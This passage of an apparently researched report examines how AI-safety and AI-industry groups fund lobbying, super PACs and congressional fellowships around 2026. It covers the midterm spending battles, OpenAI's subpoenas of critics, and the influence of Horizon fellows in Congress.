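| Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Outcome | Law since 2025; report due in January 2027 | Resembles part of Beall's request |
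| Stop the ten-year ban on state AI laws | Outcome | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Weak, because many other groups opposed the ban |
| Independent audits of AI companies | Outcome, in voluntary form | White House Accord; compulsory version in the FRONTIER Act | Advocates asked first, but wanted a legal duty |
| Licence frontier models (Romney and colleagues) | Text | Died with the 2023–2025 Congress | Unclear |
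| Federal testing for loss of control (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Text | Not enacted | Scientists testified before the sponsors wrote their texts |
| Screen synthetic DNA orders | Text | Not enacted | The June letter came after the bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Text | Under revision; must be reintroduced in January | Strong for particular clauses, since sponsors credit outside feedback |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Text | Not enacted | Moran's interest predates the breach, but its source is unknown |
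| Tighter chip export controls | Text | In the defence package, awaiting passage | Former officials argued for controls; the Nvidia scandal better explains the timing |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Text | Sanders and Casar announced a bill in September | Resembles the 2025 statement, which the sponsors do not cite |

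## How the groups are set up and paid for

The groups behind most of these letters and bill comments spend money through several kinds of legal body, because US law sets different limits on research, lobbying and election work. Donors to a charity, known as a 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return the charity must stay out of elections. Many charities choose to have a fixed formula set their lobbying limit. They may lobby with 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year could therefore lobby with

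$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000,

or 8% of its budget. An advocacy nonprofit has no such ceiling, but its donors get no deduction. Some organisations therefore run a charity for research and an advocacy nonprofit for lobbying, often under the same leaders.

### What the records disclose

| Record | What the filer must disclose | What the filer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return (Form 990) | Yearly income and spending, senior staff's pay, grants made, a charity's lobbying costs | Donors' names, in the public copy |
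| Lobbying report | Quarterly spending to the nearest $10,000, lobbyists' names, issues and bills, chambers and agencies contacted | Which members the lobbyists met, what they asked for, advertising to the public |
| Election filing | A super PAC's spending, and the name and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 | The people who fund a nonprofit or company that gives to the super PAC |
| Funder's grant database | Nothing, because publication is voluntary | Any grant the funder prefers to keep private |

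With the usual extension, a nonprofit can file its tax return for 2026 in November 2027, a year after the elections it tried to influence. Super PACs report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but they can list a nonprofit as the donor, which hides the people who gave the nonprofit its money. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, calculates that nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the record set in 2020. That total leaves out many online advertisements, which the disclosure rules largely do not cover.

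A lobbying total can greatly understate a company's political spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in one year, while Anthropic alone gave $40 million to a single political nonprofit in 2026.

### Three advocacy groups

Brad Carson and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded the advocacy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. Carson represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for two terms, then worked in weapons intelligence for the Navy in Iraq and in senior Pentagon posts. Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* reports that he left the presidency of the University of Tulsa in 2025 to run ARI and its affiliate, the Center for Responsible Innovation, full time. He called congressional staff "a very important audience" for his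 work because members face an overwhelming number of issues.

ARI does much of the field's direct advocacy to Congress, including several of the letters to officials. In September 2026 it added a state policy branch that offers expertise to legislators in all 50 states. Carson said that the states "can no longer be treated as a secondary front", according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took much of its text from state laws, which supports his view.

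*Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, a page by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and both ARI founders among the group's donors. The page gives no amounts, and the law does not require ARI to disclose them. ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and from anyone outside the United States. But Carson also leads Public First Action, which accepts money from Anthropic. ARI's rule covers only its own funding, and a senator who meets Carson may find it hard to separate Carson's two roles.

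The Alliance for Secure AI, a charity founded in Washington in 2025, works mainly on public opinion. Its founder and chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement and ran campaigns for Republicans including Senator John Cornyn. The Alliance began with a six-figure advertising campaign that carried different warnings for different political audiences. In November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in San Francisco, asking for a freeze on new models. Lawsuits do not count towards a charity's lobbying limit, so a group with little money for lobbying can still pursue its aims in court.

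The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the charity that organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The charity does research and public education, while the Action Fund lobbies. In its best-known campaign, the Action Fund was one of the official sponsors of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but the campaign helped lead to SB 53, a milder law that Wiener wrote the following year and that members of Congress later copied.

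### Where the philanthropic money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of this work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises officials on AI and security.

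CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research office and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He became president of RAND in 2022, and the following year Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted RAND more than $15 million, largely for work on emerging technology. Coefficient Giving also supports the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in congressional offices.

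Open Philanthropy has funded CSET, RAND and ARI, but a congressional aide who hears the same concern from all three might count three independent opinions. The shared funding does not mean that Open Philanthropy dictated the opinion. Foundations tend to pick people who already share their worries, and ARI says that it operates "fully independently of our donors". The groups also depend on Open Philanthropy to different degrees. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so $15 million gave Open Philanthropy limited power over it. CSET could hardly have opened at the size it did without its founding grant.

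The Future of Life Institute has a separate source of funding, which helps explain why it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence when many other groups do not. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Public First Action and its party committees

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the advocacy nonprofit Public First Action in 2025. Its immediate purpose was to counter the AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. The two men first hoped to raise $50 million. Carson told Roll Call that they would support candidates who opposed selling the best American chips to China and wanted "reasonable guardrails around AI".

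Public First Action works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First can give to both sides. Separate committees are useful in primaries, where a Republican candidate would not want help from a committee that also pays for Democrats' ads. The Public First committee mostly passes money on. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) shows that the committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 and transferred $3.3 million.

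On 30 June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the AI industry's campaign spending. Outsiders cannot check the total because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

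Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, which together make up no more than 40% of its funding. The nonprofit had announced a total of $80 million before the second gift, so the total after it must have been at least $100 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share at half, apparently by dividing $40 million by the earlier total.

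Anthropic barred the use of its February gift in federal elections, but disclosed this only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Most journalists had assumed that the gift would pay for campaign advertisements. Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift with the same restriction, which also covers state and local races.

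The restriction probably has little effect on Public First Action. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, an advocacy nonprofit must keep election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends $100 million, at least $50 million must go to something other than elections, such as advertisements about policy, and Anthropic's $40 million can cover most of that. The other donors' $60 million can pay for election work up to the limit. This calculation doesn't hold if those donors also restrict their money, or if the tax authorities allow less than half.

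Policy advertising can also closely resemble election advertising. In one advertisement, the nonprofit said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. It did not tell people how to vote, so the advertisement did not necessarily count as election work.

Anthropic's employees face no such restriction when they give their own money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the largest donors to the Public First super PAC. Dario Amodei gave $1 million and his colleague Peter Lofgren gave $999,900. They and three other Anthropic employees on the list gave about $3.15 million, or 64% of the $4.91 million the super PAC had raised by the end of September. Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg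 Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Like its rival, it has one group that supports Democrats (Think Big), one that supports Republicans (American Mission), and an advocacy nonprofit (Build American AI) that does not disclose its donors.

Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its election filing for almost the same period records $50.3 million (Leading the Future, 2026). Some of the difference may have gone to affiliates, including the nonprofit. Some may have been pledged but not yet received, since a later report described the network's money as "committed". Announcing a large total can frighten opponents whether or not the money has arrived.

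The network's super PACs raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed, a site that compiles election filings. About 93% of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

Leading the Future's spending is harder to follow than these receipts. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the election filings of both networks. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises that analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. The filings therefore name those companies but not the firms that made or placed the advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026 that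 this broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

The network changed its message to suit its audience. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

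Public First's committees also ran advertisements that had little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) cites one that simply quoted Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Such advertisements may earn a legislator's gratitude, but an election win that relied on them is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

### The Bores race and the November results

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count. Of this, $21.3 million went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. It spent about $8.2 million against him, while Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

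The victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. Public First Action's ten-day fundraising surge came at about the same time as the primary. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports these details and the November results.

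| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC receipts in election filings | $12.9 million (incomplete) | $80.8 million |
| Spending on federal candidates in election filings | $23.3 million | $37.3 million |
| Total midterm spending reported after the election | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |

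The figure for Public First's receipts comes from Citation Needed and must be incomplete, because the same site counts far more spending than receipts. Super PACs report advertising within days but name their donors later. The $40 million difference between Public First's own spending total and the filings probably includes policy advertisements and state races, which do not appear as spending on federal candidates.

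The win rates, 59% and 85%, are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, most of whom would have won without help. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler also observed in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from such races. By late October Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in the bank at its last filing.

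When Leading the Future did take risks, it often lost. Its largest late bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at more than $4.1 million, and Miller and colleagues put it at $4.8 million. Part of this came from Building the Future, a new super PAC that spent $2.51 million on her, according to Transformer. A super PAC that starts late can spend millions before voters learn who funded it. In early December, the tracker still listed no receipts for Building the Future because the tracker's figures stopped at the end of September.

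Public First backed fewer winners, but some of them had already worked on AI policy. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter the House in January. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. If that money decided the race, it was probably the network's most valuable spending in the House, but it's unclear whether it did, because local issues and her opponent also affected the result.

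The two networks support some of the same candidates, and a candidate's donors are a poor guide to how the candidate will vote on catastrophic risk. Both networks spent money on Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. Leading the Future also endorsed Gottheimer, whom Public First Action praised in an advertisement, and Sam Liccardo, who led one of September's letters demanding AI safeguards. It spent about $259,000 on Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, though it had reason to support him because his original draft contained the broad preemption that the industry wanted.

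Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and he lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

### Does Anthropic gain from the rules it pays for?

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation to hold back its competitors. They also call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while he builds ever stronger models (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, 2026). The company says its concern is sincere. When it announced the first gift, it argued that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

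The FRONTIER Act partly supports this reply, because its heaviest duties would fall on the largest companies. But its yearly audits could burden a rival that has just grown large enough to need them. Public First's other main cause, keeping advanced chips from China, would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could sincerely believe in both policies and also profit from them.

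Anthropic also has ties to the field's philanthropic funders. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Opponents use these links to portray the whole movement as a front for Anthropic. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Alliance for Secure AI's lawsuit, in which Anthropic is one of the defendants.

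Leading the Future's donors have at least as clear an interest, since its largest backers own shares in AI companies that stricter rules would constrain. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's head of global policy was said to have helped conceive the group, though both OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of the networks associated with them. Because both sides have something to gain, a legislator learns more by asking whether a proposed rule would bind the company that favours it.

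### Subpoenas, fake accounts and a foreign-influence request

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company, and wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics.

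Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home while he was having dinner. He said OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then sponsoring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for this. Encode said Musk was not paying for it.

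The question about Musk's money was fair, because a hidden sponsor would have been relevant to the case. The demand for messages about a state bill is much harder to justify. Even a lawful subpoena can weaken a small nonprofit, which has to pay lawyers and may lose donors who want to stay anonymous.

In June 2026 the Midas Project linked Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, to a set of fake social media accounts. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", pretended to be an opponent of AI and posted pro-China opinions and memes that promoted violence. Build American AI responded that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

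The most official challenge was a letter of 21 July 2026 from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), in which six Republican House members asked the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, to investigate foreign influence on the debate over AI. They wanted to know whether any groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which applies to people who do political work for foreign governments or other foreign interests.

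They targeted the network of left-wing nonprofits connected with Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which they described as the network's political arm. They complained mainly about opposition to data centres and American AI infrastructure. For evidence they relied largely on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, along with one by OpenAI and several by Fox News.

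The letter does not mention ARI, Public First Action, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety or Coefficient Giving, and it does not prove that foreigners fund the campaign against catastrophic risk. One signatory, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, so he evidently saw no conflict between the letter and the bill. The letter is still worded broadly enough to worry some groups, since it mentions "export controls", one of ARI's main subjects. But the registration law covers only those who act for a foreign principal, and ARI refuses foreign money.

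### Does money decide policy?

Political scientists have found a weaker connection between money and policy than most people expect. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 federal issues that lobbyists were working on. They drew the issues from interviews with a random sample of lobbyists so that famous battles would not dominate the study. The side with more money or staff won only slightly more often than the other. On most of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

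They offered two explanations. Sides are usually mixed coalitions, so a rich company often has poor allies and faces opponents with rich ones. Existing policy also reflects past contests between the same interests, so wealthy groups spend much of their money defending what they have. A defender can block a change by winning at any one stage.

This fits the fight over preemption. Leading the Future's donors wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and AI safety groups had far less money. But the safety groups were defending existing policy alongside many powerful allies, and Congress did not override the state laws. When the same groups ask for a federal safety law, their opponents have the advantage of defending existing policy. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made this point after the election when he said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

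The Bores race also suggests that money has limited influence, since the network that spent more lost. Al Olszewski's defeat in a Montana primary suggests the same. He complained in the Los Angeles Times that $877,000 in advertisements had "crushed" him, but he lost by 30 points, so he might well have lost without them.

Baumgartner's study is a limited guide to 2026 because his team did its research before the Supreme Court's 2010 decision that led to super PACs, and studied lobbying rather than elections. Money may also influence legislators through fear. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" members into avoiding AI safety altogether. If a member dropped a bill after watching what happened to Bores, neither the filings nor the election results would show it.

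Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

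## Fellowships that place staff in Congress

Private donors also pay the salaries of some of the people who advise Congress on AI. A congressional fellow joins the staff of a member or committee for about a year, and an outside organisation usually covers the expense. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the first fellows. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* presented the fellowship as part of an effort to focus Washington on AI catastrophe.

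Fellows have better access than almost any lobbyist. They can read drafts before publication, sit in on internal meetings and answer a senator's question within hours. Their influence is harder to show, because that requires identifying a clause in a bill or a decision that would have been different without them.

### How a fellow gets to an office

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, got the idea for the fellowship while hiring staff for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy were risky to hire, and that he knew of very few programmes that could train them. He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the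 first class.

The call for applications to Horizon's 2027 class, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes how Horizon selects and trains fellows. Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience. From January to March, those selected train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how to write for officials. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field.

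In April and May the fellows look for hosts and decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most get more than one offer. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. Its introductions can still influence where they go. Fellows usually start in the summer and work under their host's direction for up to two years. Some split that time between hosts. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who was to start at a think tank and then move to the executive branch.

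Horizon pays the salary. An ordinary fellow in the 2027 class will receive $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A Senate office therefore gains a full-time adviser for a year at a cost to Horizon of

$130,000 + $17,000 + $3,000 = $150,000,

not counting any help with moving costs. Junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, have a base salary of $78,000.

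Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The Act mostly covers staff exchanges with agencies, and congressional offices must also follow their own chamber's ethics rules. Politico did not report that any Horizon fellow had broken a rule.

Horizon says more than 90% of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. The figure was 100% when Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* evaluated the programme for donors, after it had placed just over 50 people. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, who all said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but it considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The high percentages are also hard to interpret because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to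 work in policy, and nobody has compared fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Who hosts them

The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement from early 2026 that more than 80 fellows had started full-time placements since 2022 and that it was preparing another 35, its largest class so far. In another advertisement, it put the figure for the same programme at "100+", possibly because it counted people who had not yet started. If all 35 found placements, the total would now be above 115.

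Horizon's public figures do not break down that total by chamber, party or agency. The only count by party is in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in the second half of 2025. It reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article does not name the fifteen offices or explain how it classified committees, where a fellow may work for either party's staff.

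The count is plausible but unconfirmed. Politico, the Examiner and Horizon's call together name nine congressional hosts. Five are senators' offices, three Republican and two Democratic, and the other four are committees. Fifteen placements would be less than a fifth of the 80 or more that Horizon had made by early 2026. That share is consistent with the first class, in which two in fifteen fellows went to Congress, according to a count of the biographies Open Philanthropy published.

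| Host | First class, 2022 | Hosts named since the programme began |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2 | Offices of Banks, Rounds and Young (Republicans) and Blumenthal and Heinrich (Democrats); Commerce Committee |
| House | 0 | Science Committee; Foreign Affairs Committee; Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party |
| Executive branch | 3 | White House; departments of Commerce, Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and State |
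| Think tanks | 10 | RAND, Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, the Heritage Foundation, the Foundation for American Innovation and others |

### What Politico found in 2023

When Politico published its investigation, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was organising a series of meetings on how to regulate AI. The three senators helping him lead the work, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just published a plan with Josh Hawley to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs from a closed meeting between senators and technology executives showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

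One of critics' two main complaints was that the network drew attention to the wrong dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that its concern with speculative harms would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Researchers have since tested that claim in experiments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called worries about catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

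The second complaint was that the network served the leading AI companies. Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to draft laws or brief members on subjects in which their backers had a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby using a foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

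Others repeated Politico's story in stronger terms. Within days, Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Politico had shown where the fellows worked and who paid them, but had not identified anything in a bill that came from a fellow.

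### The replies

Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when it funded them directly.

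Politico, however, had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. The sentence about catastrophic risks was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page by the time Politico looked.

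The first class shows some of both tendencies. Three of the fifteen had worked at institutes known for studying extinction or the far future, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the civil rights groups that Politico presented as a counterweight to the network, and Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness and went to a think tank project on equity. A programme seeking only believers in AI catastrophe would have had little reason to choose either.

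Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Politico reported that many experts disagreed. The two companies were divided on licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for and Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed as "picking winners". Moskovitz said any profit from his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy, which addresses his personal gain but not the worry that he might want the company to succeed.

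The host offices mostly said their own staff were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's spokesperson said his fellow had little to do with AI and concentrated on a biotechnology commission on which the senator served. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding, and that the committee had since hired the fellow permanently. Rounds's office did not reply. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

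Supporters and critics agreed that offices accept such help because Congress has few technical staff. Less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge. Congress once had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and an equivalent today would cost about $100 million, by one estimate. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would eventually become unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer in 2026 that he generally welcomed outside fellows but asked why Congress relied on others for people it "can just hire" itself.

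### Ordinary and unusual features

Outside organisations have paid for congressional staff for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a congressional fellowship since the 1970s, and both Zwetsloot and Levine cited it in their defence. The American Political Science Association's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists fellows at House Energy and Commerce, Senate Finance and several other committees.

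Sponsors with an interest in the subject are common too. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, sends its members to Congress. Its *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* credits two of them with work on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up the licensing of new reactors. This is the kind of arrangement Stretton objected to, so a rule strict enough to stop Horizon's fellows from working on AI would probably also stop nuclear engineers from working on nuclear power.

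TechCongress is the closest comparison to Horizon. Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded it after struggling to find technology experts, and modelled it on a health policy fellowship. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in Congress, more than nine times the Examiner's count for Horizon. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, the 15 members of its 2026 class advise on subjects including AI and export controls. The two programmes are on friendly terms, and TechCongress has published a photograph of their fellows touring Capitol Hill together.

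Horizon differs mainly in who funds it. Open Philanthropy had a strong view about the danger of AI when it created the fellowship, and it was funding many of the think tanks that advised the same offices. Horizon has since found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came from two organisations that manage giving accounts for private donors. The filings do not show whose money that was, so the couple's share could be higher.

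### Looking for a fellow's fingerprints

The clearest possible example of a fellow influencing policy in Politico's report is Blumenthal's licensing plan, because his fellow had just left OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured licences. But Blumenthal didn't need a fellow to suggest the idea, since Altman had made his case to Congress in person and Blumenthal had discussed licences at a public hearing in July 2023. The fellow might have shaped the details, but this is unknown because Blumenthal's office refused to answer questions.

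The most direct lobbying that Politico uncovered was by Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, rather than by a Horizon fellow. In April 2023 he emailed contacts at another funder a detailed proposal for licensing AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said this was because the document was not final. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September, and Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later Romney and three colleagues proposed licences for the largest models. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything Politico reported about a fellow, though many others also recommended licences.

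The Washington Examiner looked at the question again two years after Politico. It wrote in its headline that Horizon "secured influence", but its article shows mainly that fellows worked on export controls. According to Horizon, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee spent time "supporting export controls", and another studied them at the Commerce Department. The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced the Gain AI Act, which would give American customers first claim on advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

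As one of the Senate's firmest critics of China, Banks had his own reasons for the bill. Congress dropped it from that year's defence act, so even if the fellow wrote every word, the fellow's influence did not extend beyond the bill's text. Working on a chip bill also would not show that the fellow cared about catastrophe. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that includes Moskovitz and many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some fellows had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments.

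Fellows from other programmes have described their work more openly. Victoria Houed of TechCongress told Roll Call that she had helped to write a congressional report on competition in digital markets, and Lars Erik Schonander helped to draft proposals for renewing a federal research programme for small businesses. The clearest contribution on record by a Horizon fellow was unrelated to AI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services had helped to run the government's distribution of free Covid tests and masks.

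A fellow's influence may also leave no trace in the text of a bill. An adviser can affect a senator's opinion by choosing which experts the senator meets. Technical expertise can add to this influence. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who describes her time as Senator Mark Kelly's AI adviser in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for 19 years, and few aides would have been able to contradict her on a technical point. But Houed found that seniority and committee seats mattered more in Congress than good ideas, so a brilliant fellow in a junior member's office may achieve very little.

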